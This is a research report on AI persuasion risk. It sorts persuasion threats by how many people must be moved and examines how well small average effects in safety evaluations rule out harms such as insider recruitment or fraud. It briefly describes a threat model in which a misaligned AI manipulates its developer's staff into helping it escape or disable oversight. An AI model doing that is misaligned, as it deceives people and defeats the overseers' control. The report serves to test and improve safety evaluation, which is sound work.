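# Which AI persuasion threats need mass opinion shifts and which need influence over one person

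## What an inability argument about persuasion claims

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, usually a chatbot, to change what people believe or do. The skill that helps a charity collect signatures could also help someone swing an election, draw a teenager into a violent movement, talk an employee into leaking secrets, cheat people out of their savings or sway an official's judgment. Companies that build the most capable models (frontier models) therefore test how persuasive they are. When they measure a small effect, they sometimes offer it as a reason to think the model is safe. How good a reason it is depends on which of those harms is being considered.

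A developer can still argue that even a very good persuader cannot move people far enough to do severe damage, but not that AI persuades poorly by human standards. Early systems did no better than ordinary people on average and could not match professional debaters. However, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than a group of experts that included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

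### Safety cases and inability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear and aerospace industries used safety cases long before anyone in AI did, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) notes their growing prominence in the safety policies of leading AI developers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups the arguments a developer can use into four categories: the AI is unable to cause the harm (inability), safeguards would prevent the harm (control), the AI would not cause the harm even though it could (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisers vouch for the AI (deference).

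An inability argument is the simplest of these. It is also strict, because the claim must hold with every safeguard removed, as if anyone could download the model and modify it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, observed that developers were then relying mostly on inability arguments, explicitly or implicitly. Google has since made this reasoning company policy. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the danger thresholds, one of which concerns manipulation, counts as acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" for severe harm.

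A developer starts such an argument with a threat model, a stated path from what the AI can do to a specific harm, including who the target is and what that person must do. Testers then design a proxy evaluation, a test on a safe or convenient task whose result they take as evidence about the dangerous one. They try hard to make the model succeed, including by fine-tuning it (training it further on worked examples). If it still fails by a comfortable margin, they infer that it would also fail at the dangerous task.

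Goemans and colleagues work this through for hacking. Their proxy is a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. If the model does badly on the puzzles, the developer concludes that it could not help an amateur break into, say, a power grid. Goemans and colleagues call this step substitution because it replaces a claim about power grids with a claim about puzzles. The step holds only if the puzzles and test conditions resemble the real world closely enough that a model that fails the puzzles would also fail at the real task. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument and warns that such a case might be neither sufficient nor sound, even for near-term systems.

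For persuasion, that further claim is the weak point.

### Why persuasion needs a proxy

A hacking test can use a mock-up of the target so that no one gets hurt if the attack works, but the target of persuasion is a person. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) points out that manipulation tests, unlike many other tests of dangerous capabilities, need human participants to be realistic. But researchers must not have a model recruit a real spy to find out whether it can, and a researcher who succeeded in radicalizing a volunteer would have caused the harm the test was meant to prevent.

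Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) regard inducing real harm in an experiment as indefensible, so their Google DeepMind study of 10,101 participants, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, uses changes in belief and behaviour on questions of public policy, finance and health as a proxy for harmful outcomes. Even though the stakes were low, they ended each session with a debriefing video and a compulsory comprehension quiz. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) adds that behaviour in the lab does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors" and that the company is still exploring how to run ethical tests at higher stakes, such as on deeply held personal beliefs.

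Clymer and colleagues advise developers to show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task, so they can see how far the model is from doing the real one. This is harder for persuasion than for hacking. Hacking puzzles come in graded difficulties, but it is much less clear what the easier versions of espionage are, or how many levels of difficulty lie between changing someone's mind about bank regulation and getting them to copy classified files.

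### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one design. The largest example is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. It runs like this:

1. The researchers hire adults through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay.
2. Each participant reads a statement of a political opinion and marks how far they agree, on a scale from 0 to 100.
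3. A random draw sends the participant either to a treatment group, which talks with a model under instructions to argue for a fixed position, or to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation.
4. The treatment group chats by text for two to ten turns. The average was seven turns and nine minutes.
5. Participants answer the same question again.
6. The researchers subtract the control group's mean answer from the treatment group's.

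The random draw makes the two groups alike before the conversation starts, apart from chance differences. With samples this large, any sizeable gap at the end comes from the conversation.

Other teams vary the parts, and some variations change what the result means. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the control group flipped through information cards that favored one side. The result therefore measures how much a manipulative chatbot adds to one-sided reading. If the cards persuade anyone at all, that figure will be lower than it would have been against a control group that saw nothing persuasive. Someone judging an inability argument should check what the control group did before considering the size of the effect.

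The outcome also varies. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a conversation with an AI model could persuade people to sign real petitions under their own names. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. In the second of two experiments, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

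### What the numbers mean

The average effect is the difference in mean outcome between people exposed to the persuasion and a comparison group. If the comparison group ends at a mean of 50 out of 100 and the exposed group at 59, the average effect is 9 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points across the conditions they tested, and they estimate 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

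"Percentage points" can refer to two different things here, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. The 9.4 is a distance on an opinion scale. It does not mean that 9.4 people in every hundred changed sides; many may have moved from 30 to 40 and still disagreed. The 19.7 in the petition experiment is a share of people. To take an invented example of that kind, if 30 in 100 people in the control group back a proposal and 51 in 100 in the treatment group do, the shift is 21 percentage points. (It is a rise of 70 percent, which is why careful writers keep "percent" and "percentage points" apart.)

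Researchers also report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the mean. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, an effect of half a standard deviation is 0.7 points. This unit lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but it doesn't show what anyone did.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives one result in all three forms. A single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers treated one of the questions as a yes-or-no ballot, the shift was 21 percentage points. A reader might find the first figure small and the last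 alarming, though both describe the effect of the same conversation. The first can't be converted into the last at a fixed rate, because the ballot figure depends on how many people were close to the line between yes and no.

The same study shows how much the size of the effect depends on the experiment's design. For eight weeks before that conversation, the researchers had given another group a general-purpose chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the conversation did, and shifted answers to the ballot question by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The topic never came up for four in ten of these users. Researchers usually pay participants to have a persuasive conversation, so their experiments measure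 the effect once a conversation is under way. The appropriate figure for a safety argument depends on the threat. The lower figure is more accurate for a company that secretly biases a popular chatbot. It fits less well for a fraudster whose victim is already replying, because the figure was low partly due to the difficulty of getting a conversation on the topic started.

### The inference

With these terms in hand, the argument fits on three lines:

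1. The model's average effect on people is small.
2. Severe harm needs large influence.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm.

The claim that the effect is small needs more support than it often gets. A developer has to show that the effect stays small even after serious effort to make the model more persuasive, and such effort can make a large difference. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent through extra training and 27 percent through better instructions. One of their training methods raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. A developer who tests only the product as shipped, under one set of instructions, underestimates the model's ability.

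Opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure if the harm is an act. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far a version of the AI moved opinion and how many signatures it won (0.05 across 15 conditions in one experiment, 0.18 across 8 in the other). This is limited evidence, because eight data points are few and the eight persuasion strategies were about equally good at winning signatures, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Still, piling up facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign. Signing a petition is among the least demanding political acts, so if opinion is a doubtful guide to whether people will sign, it is a worse guide to whether somebody would commit a crime.

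Even if the average effect on both opinions and acts is small, the argument still depends on the premise that severe harm needs large influence. That premise doesn't specify how many people must be influenced. "Large" could mean a slight push on a million voters or persuading one engineer to steal the company's secrets. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), puts both kinds of influence in one definition, describing harmful manipulation as targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A test that suits one kind of target may be nearly useless for the other.

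A small average effect is good evidence against harms that require many people to change their minds, because a plan that depends on a broad shift will probably fail if people in general barely move. It is weak evidence against harms that require only one person to change, because the average can also be small when almost everyone stays put and a few people move a lot. Differences of this sort are lost in the published averages. In the large British study, the average effect was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 among participants who had started out disagreeing.

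A large average effect on petition signing doesn't show that a model could turn anyone into a spy. Average effects, large or small, are mostly the wrong measure for harms that require influence over only one person.

Dassanayake and colleagues are concerned that an AI system inside the company that built it could manipulate staff into helping it escape. A single compliant employee might be enough, so they base their threshold on how often an attempt succeeds. Their example of an acceptable result is 99 percent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 percent of the time on every task in the test. When they proposed this in 2025, nobody had run a test in which a model tried to manipulate people into disabling oversight or handing over sensitive data.

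## How to sort threats by the number of people and the size of the shift

To find out what evidence a threat model calls for, a developer or reviewer can answer six questions about it, in this order:

1. How many people must move for the harm to occur? This is the number of targets needed. One employee can leak a file, while a national election may take tens of thousands of votes.
2. How many people could the attacker approach? They make up the pool, which includes only people who would serve the purpose. For a secret file, that means the staff who can open it, not everyone on the payroll.
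3. Must it be particular people? If only one person can sign a permit, the attacker can't turn to somebody easier.
4. How far must each person move, and is the outcome an opinion or an act? The required shift runs from a slight change of opinion to a costly or criminal act.
5. How many attempts can the attacker make before someone notices? An advertisement can fail with a million people and do its sponsor no harm. A failed attempt to recruit an employee may end in a call to the security department.
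6. How long must the change last? A voter has to keep the new opinion until polling day and a fraud victim only until the payment clears, but a spy may have to stay loyal for years.

The first three answers determine the type of threat. The other three show how hard it is to carry out and what a test would have to measure. If a plot needs 50,000 voters out of a million, it has to persuade one person in 20, so the persuader must be able to influence fairly ordinary people. A plot that needs only one of 5,000 employees can rely on someone very unusual.

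Detection can sharply reduce the number of people an attacker can approach. If one approach in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who approaches all 5,000 employees would gain five recruits on average. If security staff catch the attacker after ten approaches, the chance of gaining any recruits is only about 1 in 100. A chatbot makes it easier to approach many people, but employees can still report the approaches.

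### Three kinds of threat

A population threat requires persuading a sizeable share or number of people in a large group, as in most elections. A pool threat requires persuading only one or a few people out of many, whoever they are. A named-person threat requires persuading one particular person. This division was made for this report to judge inability arguments, and none of the published taxonomies discussed below contains it.

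The familiar split between mass and individual persuasion is too coarse because "individual" covers both a recruiter who needs any one of 5,000 employees and a lobbyist who has to win over one particular minister. The recruiter can fail with 4,999 employees and still succeed, and can look for someone who is in debt or furious with the boss. Such a plot depends on the tail, the small share of people who move far more than the average. The lobbyist has to persuade whoever holds the office and has no one else to try if that minister is hard to persuade.

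"Mass" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that many people receive a message or that many people change their minds. A fraudster may write to as many people as a national campaign does and still profit even if nearly all of them delete the message.

### The five threats

The table gives typical answers for five threats, breaking fraud and the capture of officials into narrower cases. The quantities are rough guides, and a specific threat model may need different ones.

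| Threat | Targets needed | Pool | Particular people? | Required shift | Attempts before detection | How long it must last | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Thousands or more, depending on the margin | The electorate | No | Slight: a changed vote, or staying home | Millions | Until polling day | Population |
| Radicalization toward violence | One | Everyone the recruiter can reach | No | Extreme: a violent crime | Thousands or more | Weeks or months, until the attack | Pool |
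| Insider recruitment | One | Staff with the right access | No, if several have it | Very large: usually a crime | A few, perhaps dozens | Until the leak, or for years | Pool |
| Fraud in bulk | A tiny share of those approached | Millions | No | Moderate: a payment | Millions | Minutes to weeks | Pool |
| Fraud against one high-value target | One | The one or two people who can release the money | Yes | A very large payment that seems legitimate | A few | Until the transfer clears | Named person |
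| Official capture: sole decision-maker | One | One | Yes | One decision, sometimes a close call | A few, or many if they pass for routine advice | Until the decision is final | Named person |
| Official capture: committee | As many as the majority lacks, often one to three | Members still open to persuasion | Partly | A vote | A few per member | Until the vote | Small pool or named person |
| Official capture: legislature | Often dozens | Hundreds of members | Partly | A vote, perhaps against the party | Many, through ordinary lobbying | Until the vote | Population |

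Election manipulation is a population threat because changing one person's vote almost never changes the result. Voting itself is easy, since it is private and legal, and a voter who barely prefers one candidate needs only a small shift in opinion to choose another.

Radicalization toward violence is a pool threat, because one attacker can kill many people and the recruiter doesn't care who that attacker is. An extremist party that wants seats in parliament needs a smaller shift in many more people, so its recruitment belongs with election manipulation.

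Insider recruitment is also a pool threat wherever several people have the same access. It requires a very large shift, because the employee risks their career and possibly prison. Anyone who refuses may report the approach, so the attacker gets far fewer attempts than an extremist recruiting online.

Bulk fraud can succeed with any victim, and every payment is a gain, so the fraudster doesn't need to persuade a minimum share of people. The required shift is smaller than the loss suggests, because victims think they are paying a bill or helping a relative, not doing something wrong.

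The same is true of the finance director who wires millions to a fraudster, but the fraudster has to deceive one of the very few people who can release the money, which makes this a named-person threat. The fraudster may have time for long preparation but only one or two tries.

When an official decides alone, persuasion has to work on that particular person. The shift required can still be much smaller than in espionage, because the official may only have to decide a doubtful case one way rather than the other, and advice to do so looks like ordinary work.

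A committee is a small pool if several members are open to persuasion. A legislature is usually a small-scale population threat. For example, if a bill has 171 supporters in a chamber of 400 and needs 201 votes, a lobbyist has to win over 30 of the other 229 members, or 13 percent.

### Threats that change kind

A very close election is more like a pool threat. Suppose one candidate leads by 500 votes, 50,250 to 49,750. If 251 of the leader's voters switch, the other candidate wins, because each switch narrows the lead by two votes. That is about one in 200 of the leader's voters, and it doesn't matter which ones switch.

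Swinging a close election is still much harder than finding one recruit. If one approach in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who reaches all the leader's voters will switch about 50 of them and lose. The same success rate would be more than enough for an attacker who needs only one recruit among several thousand employees. Attackers also seldom know in advance which election will be that close, so they have to spread their effort over many that won't be.

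When an attacker tries to influence an official through public opinion, the threat has two steps that should be sorted separately. First, public opinion has to shift, which is a population threat, and then the official has to give in to it. A small average effect on the public is good evidence that the first step will fail.

The attacker may be able to fake that step, though. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI-controlled accounts, which keep lasting identities and coordinate with little human oversight, could create an illusion of majority agreement. They mainly worry that citizens will adjust their opinions to fit the supposed majority, but an official could also be misled about what voters want. The plot then becomes a named-person threat, and it can work without changing any voter's mind.

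Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms could harass politicians, whistleblowers and journalists until they withdraw from public life. Such harassment is closer to coercion than to persuasion, and an experiment on opinion change is irrelevant to it.

Suppose a committee of nine stands five to four against a proposal. Persuading any one of the five opponents is enough to pass it, so this is a pool threat with a pool of five. If four of them have publicly committed to their position, only the fifth is left to target, and this becomes a named-person threat. A high chance of success in a large pool is little evidence of a high chance in a small one, because 5,000 employees probably include somebody with serious debts or a grudge, but five committee members may well not.

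Whether bulk fraud is a population threat or a pool threat depends on how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, defines severe economic damage as hundreds of billions of dollars. If victims lose $1,000 each on average, even $100 billion takes 100 million victims, so bulk fraud is a population threat by that standard. If a developer counts the ruin of a few hundred pensioners as severe, it is a pool threat. Whoever writes the threat model therefore has to decide how much harm counts as severe before answering the first question.

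The number of people also depends on whose point of view the threat model takes. A company's security team is concerned with one specific person, its finance director, while a fraudster who doesn't care which of 10,000 companies he robs has 10,000 finance directors to choose from. An AI developer should usually take the fraudster's view, because people could use its model against all of those companies.

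### What published taxonomies record

Existing taxonomies mostly sort persuasion by how it works or by what it damages. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) bases its model of manipulation risk on the one in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024). That paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that weaken a person's ability to decide. It also distinguishes harm in the process, such as a loss of autonomy, from harm in the outcome.

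Their map of harms has eight headings: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy. It does not classify harms by the number of people targeted. Its examples of economic harm include one user who quits a job after a mental health chatbot advises avoiding public places, and a scam campaign that costs many people their pensions. Radicalization appears under sociocultural harm, and the adoption of "radical and harmful beliefs" appears under political harm.

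*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, uses much the same scheme and calls its starting point standard. Akbulut and colleagues also define manipulation by its process, as influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason.

The process of persuasion is the right thing to examine when judging whether an AI system has wronged the person it talked to, but it can mislead in an inability argument. A recruiter might win over an employee with genuine documents about the employer's misconduct, and the employer would lose the same secrets as if the documents were forged. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion can have harmful outcomes.

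They list conditions that can make people easier to persuade, including youth, loneliness, poverty, little knowledge of the subject and a well-timed message. An attacker with a large pool can search for people who meet these conditions, while one with a named target can choose only the timing.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats targeting as one of the marks of manipulation. It also contrasts individuals with populations, but its concern there is moral. Steering a user away from a considered choice may benefit society and still be paternalistic toward that user.

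The European Union's code of practice comes closest to giving a count of the people targeted. Its definition of harmful manipulation names large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, but gives no numbers. It also omits people who fit neither group, such as a junior administrator with the right password.

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, also lists features that help mark a risk as systemic, including that the risk grows with the model's reach and that a few actors or events can do disproportionate damage. These two features resemble the distinction between a population threat and a pool threat, but they apply to every risk in the code, from hacking to biological weapons, and neither refers to the number of people persuaded. EPD asked for a taxonomy with more concrete threats and proposed ones that concern elections, such as personalized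 political ads and fake messages that discourage people from voting.

### One score for every threat

Sorting errors are easiest to see when a developer assesses "persuasion risk" as a single item. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put scams, elections and the theft of secrets on one scale. A model at the Medium level persuades about as well as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person, and OpenAI thought such a model would help scammers and get-out-the-vote campaigns. At High, the model matches a "country-wide change agent". At Critical, it can convince "almost anyone" to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI listed controlling nation-states and extracting secrets among its uses.

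This is a reasonable ranking of persuasive skill, but it doesn't match how much skill each threat requires. A model needs to convince only one person to get a secret out of a company. A model that succeeds with one employee in 5,000 is far below Critical and might rate no higher than Medium, and the framework allowed OpenAI to release models rated Medium. OpenAI recognized that a Medium model could act like a large and very cheap workforce for social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), yet it placed the extraction of secrets two levels higher, at Critical.

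By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached Medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and the company had removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work on technical standards and state laws for showing where AI-made content comes from. Such measures might help voters who see a fake video, but they would do little for an employee whom a chatbot is cultivating in private.

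In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that no society-level response could deal with a model that met the old Critical definition. That seems right, but he concedes too much, because a pool threat can succeed with a far weaker model. The 2025 framework kept social engineering as part of "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI classed long-range autonomy as a research area, not one of the risks it tracks most closely.

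A developer may also have sorted a threat wrongly if the harm it describes doesn't match the result it reports. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the danger as manipulation of society and scores each model on the mean shift in opinion and the share of attempts that succeed. These two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Doubao-Seed-1.8 shifted opinion more on average than Qwen3-Max (3.64 against 3.25) but succeeded less often (82.2 percent against 95.5 percent).

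The mean is more relevant to an election, and the success rate to a committee member whom a lobbyist can approach only once. But success here means a changed opinion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the previous edition, describes the test, in which the target is a "voter" who gives an opinion before and after the conversation. Reading 95.5 percent as the chance of recruiting a spy would be the same sorting error, but it would overstate the threat.

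Google also gave a single verdict on harmful manipulation when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its danger threshold is the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. The threshold doesn't specify how many people must be affected. The word "systematically" suits a threat to a population, but a recruiter with a large pool of targets can succeed even if almost every attempt fails.

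The main test had 610 participants and compared chatbot conversations with flashcards. It measured participants' opinions and whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition. The chatbots beat the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro did not do significantly better than its predecessor, and the results were well below the level that would have raised an alert. Outside testers used about 75,000 prompts to examine radicalization and harms to democracy, but they counted the model's harmful responses, not the people it persuaded. A reviewer could accept the main test as some evidence about elections but would still need separate evidence on recruitment, high-value fraud and influence over officials.

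## What an average effect can and cannot rule out

When an average effect is small, a few people may still have shifted a lot, but the average limits how many. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

### How many people can have moved far

Suppose nobody moves away from the position the AI argues for. If the average shift towards it is 5 points on a 100-point scale, 100 people have moved 500 points in total. Ten people who each moved 50 points would account for all 500, so at most 10 percent can have moved that far, and the share reaches 10 percent only if nobody else moved. In general, the share of people who moved at least t points cannot exceed the average shift divided by t.

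This limit is useful for ruling out threats that need mass opinion shifts. If a plan needs one voter in five to move 50 points, a true mean shift of 5 points rules it out. The limit is almost useless for ruling out a recruiter who needs one of 5,000 employees, because a mean of 5 still allows 10 percent of them, or 500 people, to move 50 points. The mean would have to be 0.01 points or less to lower the limit to one in 5,000. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 50 million people in each group to measure the mean that precisely.

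The limit is also much looser if some people react against the AI, because their backward moves can cancel out large forward moves by others. Suppose 70 percent of people rise by 50 points and 30 percent fall by 100. The mean change is again 5 points (35 minus 30). If m is the mean change and b is the furthest anyone can move backwards, the limit becomes (m + b)/(t + b). On a 100-point scale with no other information, b is 100, so the limit is (5 + 100)/(50 + 100), or 70 percent. If nobody moves back by more than 10 points, the limit is 25 percent.

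The 70 percent case is far-fetched, and readers could usually detect it from the full data. It would require three in ten people in the control group to answer exactly 100 and three in ten in the treatment group to answer exactly 0. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) derives the tightest limits that follow from all the answers in both groups. If a developer publishes only the means, readers can calculate only looser limits.

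Even with complete data, researchers cannot tell how far each person moved. The effect on one participant is the difference between the answer they gave after the conversation and the answer they would have given without it, and researchers observe only one of these answers. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website where 50% of users click a button before a redesign and 50% click it afterward. The redesign may have affected nobody, or it may have reversed every user's choice.

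Background information about participants can narrow the range considerably, as *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) also points out. Suppose half of the people in each group sign a petition. Based on those figures alone, the AI could have persuaded as many as half of all participants to sign and dissuaded the other half. But if 90 percent of older people and 10 percent of younger people sign in both groups, the AI can have won over at most 10 percent of participants, because only 10 percent of older people would not have signed without the AI and only 10 percent of younger people signed with it.

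Kallus's limits are especially helpful for rare acts. If 2 percent of the people who talk to the AI later do the act, the AI can have persuaded at most 2 percent of them to do it, however much their opinions changed. For a threat that needs one person to do something drastic, counting acts is therefore much more informative than averaging opinions.

### One convert in a thousand

Suppose that one person in 1,000 is so susceptible that a conversation moves them the full 100 points. Those people add 0.1 points to the mean. Suppose also that 421 people talk to the AI and 189 are in the control group, as in Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro, and that answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error, which is roughly how far chance alone throws off the difference between the groups, is

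25 × √(1/421 + 1/189) ≈ 2.2 points.

That is 22 times as large as the 0.1 points the researchers would be looking for.

If one person in 1,000 would be converted, the chance that a treatment group of 421 includes no such person is 0.999^421, or 66 percent. If one did take part, the group's mean would rise by 0.24 points, only about a ninth of the standard error.

With about a million people in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 points. They still couldn't tell from the mean whether one person in 1,000 had gone from 0 to 100 or everyone had moved 0.1 points. Comparing the spread of answers would not help much either, because someone who goes from 0 to 100 is as far from a mean of 50 afterwards as before. The researchers would have to compare the number of very large changes in each group, since a few people in the control group will also show one after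 misreading the question or clicking on the wrong end of the scale. Some experiments on conspiracy beliefs report how many people changed their minds a lot.

A small sample also makes it harder to rule out population threats. With a standard error of 2.2, a measured effect of 5 points is compatible with a true effect from about 0.7 to 9.3 points. At 9.3, nearly 19 percent of people could have moved 50 points, even if nobody moved backwards. A developer who wants to rule out a threat should use the upper end of the range.

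### When every attempt fails

A developer could instead test the act itself. If a model tries to talk 421 people into something and fails every time, its true success rate may still be above zero, because a rare success may not show up in 421 attempts.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained to surgeons how to put an upper limit on the rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the p that makes this chance 5 percent, since at any higher rate n straight failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time. For n above 30, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series,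 the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

For 421 failures the limit is 3/421, or 0.7 percent. That may sound reassuring, but an attacker can try more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With a success rate of 0.7 percent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 76 percent. To keep that chance at or below 1 percent, the success rate must be no higher than about 0.005 percent, and showing that would take about 60,000 trials without a success.

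| Trials without a success | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of a success in 10 approaches, at that rate | In 200 approaches | In 5,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 421 | 0.7% | 7% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 6% | 78% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 1% | 22% |

Whether a trial is large enough therefore depends on how many approaches the attacker can make. Dassanayake and colleagues give an example of an acceptable result: 99 percent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Showing this would take about 4,600 failures in a row. That standard is reasonable if security staff will catch the attacker within ten approaches. If the attacker can make 200, a model that only just met the standard would have an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

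These percentages are worst cases, but readers can easily mistake them for forecasts. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit in further calculations to be cautious can backfire. It recommends starting with what is already known about the success rate, updating that with the results, and using the full range of rates that remain plausible.

The answer then depends heavily on the starting belief. Someone who began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would, after 421 failures, put the chance of at least one success in the next 200 attempts at 32 percent. Someone who began by expecting about one success in 10,000 attempts could put it at 1.9 percent, but would have put it at 2.0 percent before the trial, so the 421 failures barely changed that estimate. A developer who prefers this method has to defend the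 starting belief with other evidence, such as how often human recruiters succeed.

Nobody can ethically run 60,000 such trials of spy recruitment, so a developer who counts failures on a proxy task also needs some reason to believe that recruiting a real spy is much harder than the proxy.

### Attempts that share a cause

The 76 percent figure assumes that one failure has no bearing on the next attempt. Real attempts share a model, a sales pitch and often an employer. Suppose half of all companies train their staff so well that no approach works, while in the other half each approach works 1.4 percent of the time. The average rate is still 0.7 percent, but an attacker who picks one company at random and makes 200 approaches there has only a 47 percent chance of at least one success, because half the time no approach there can work. If all 200 attempts were bound to succeed or fail together,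 the chance would be 0.7 percent, the same as for a single attempt.

A developer has a real argument if the failures had a common cause that would also be present in an attack and that the attacker couldn't remove. A model's tendency to refuse to manipulate people wouldn't qualify, because an inability argument has to hold without safeguards.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. A chatbot that records what went wrong in one conversation can open the next one differently, so its 200th attempt may be much better than its first. An experiment doesn't measure this improvement if every participant talks to the same version of the model and the model has no memory of earlier conversations.

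### Attackers who choose their targets

The calculation so far also assumes that the attacker approaches people at random, which a sensible recruiter would not do. In a company with 5,000 employees, there might be five who would each agree half the time if asked to steal a file, while the others would never agree. The average success rate would then be 0.05 percent, and a test on 421 people drawn from a similar population would produce no successes 81 percent of the time.

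Even if the model is equally persuasive in every case, an attacker's chance of getting the file depends on how well they can choose whom to approach. An attacker who approaches ten of the employees at random has a 0.5 percent chance. One who first narrows the list to 100 people, including all five, and approaches ten of them has a 23 percent chance. One who knows exactly who the five are has a 97 percent chance after approaching only those five.

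Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied a similar problem with prompts in place of people. A model can behave well in a small test and still do something harmful once users send it billions of requests. If each request has its own probability of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and much of that chance often comes from the few requests most likely to cause harm. They forecast the highest probabilities in a large deployment by extrapolating from the highest ones in a small test.

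It would be very useful to do the same for persuasion, but it is harder to repeat a test on a person. Jones and colleagues can estimate a small probability for a single prompt because they can give the model the same prompt many times. A person remembers the first conversation, so researchers get one clean attempt per participant and see only whether it worked.

Researchers can at least recruit participants who resemble the likely targets. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug-safety specialists use the rule of three and notes that it also applies to subgroups. If 40 of the 421 participants had serious debts and none of them gave in, the upper limit on the rate of giving in for that group is 3/40, or 7.5 percent. At that rate, ten approaches to such people would have a 54 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For a recruitment threat,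 a study of 421 people in debt would provide much better evidence than a study of 421 members of the general public.

It is uncertain how well an attacker could pick out susceptible people. In the large British study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 15.9 points among everyone. An attacker could easily find out whether someone disagrees, but part of the difference may arise because people who disagree have more room to move on the scale.

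In the eight-week experiment with a secretly biased chatbot, Velez and colleagues found larger effects among the heaviest users and somewhat larger ones among people who already trusted the platform (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.034 overall). Most of the differences between subgroups were too small to distinguish from chance. They had predicted which users would give the chatbot the most openings to bring up the topic, but those users' views shifted no more than anyone else's. An attacker may be able to choose a group whose views shift nearly twice as much as average, but these results give little reason to think that an attacker could use simple survey questions to find the one person in 1,000.

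### Evidence that people move alike

A developer could reply that these highly susceptible people are hypothetical. If persuasion affects everyone about equally, a small average effect means a small effect on each person. There is a good deal of evidence that the effects are close to equal.

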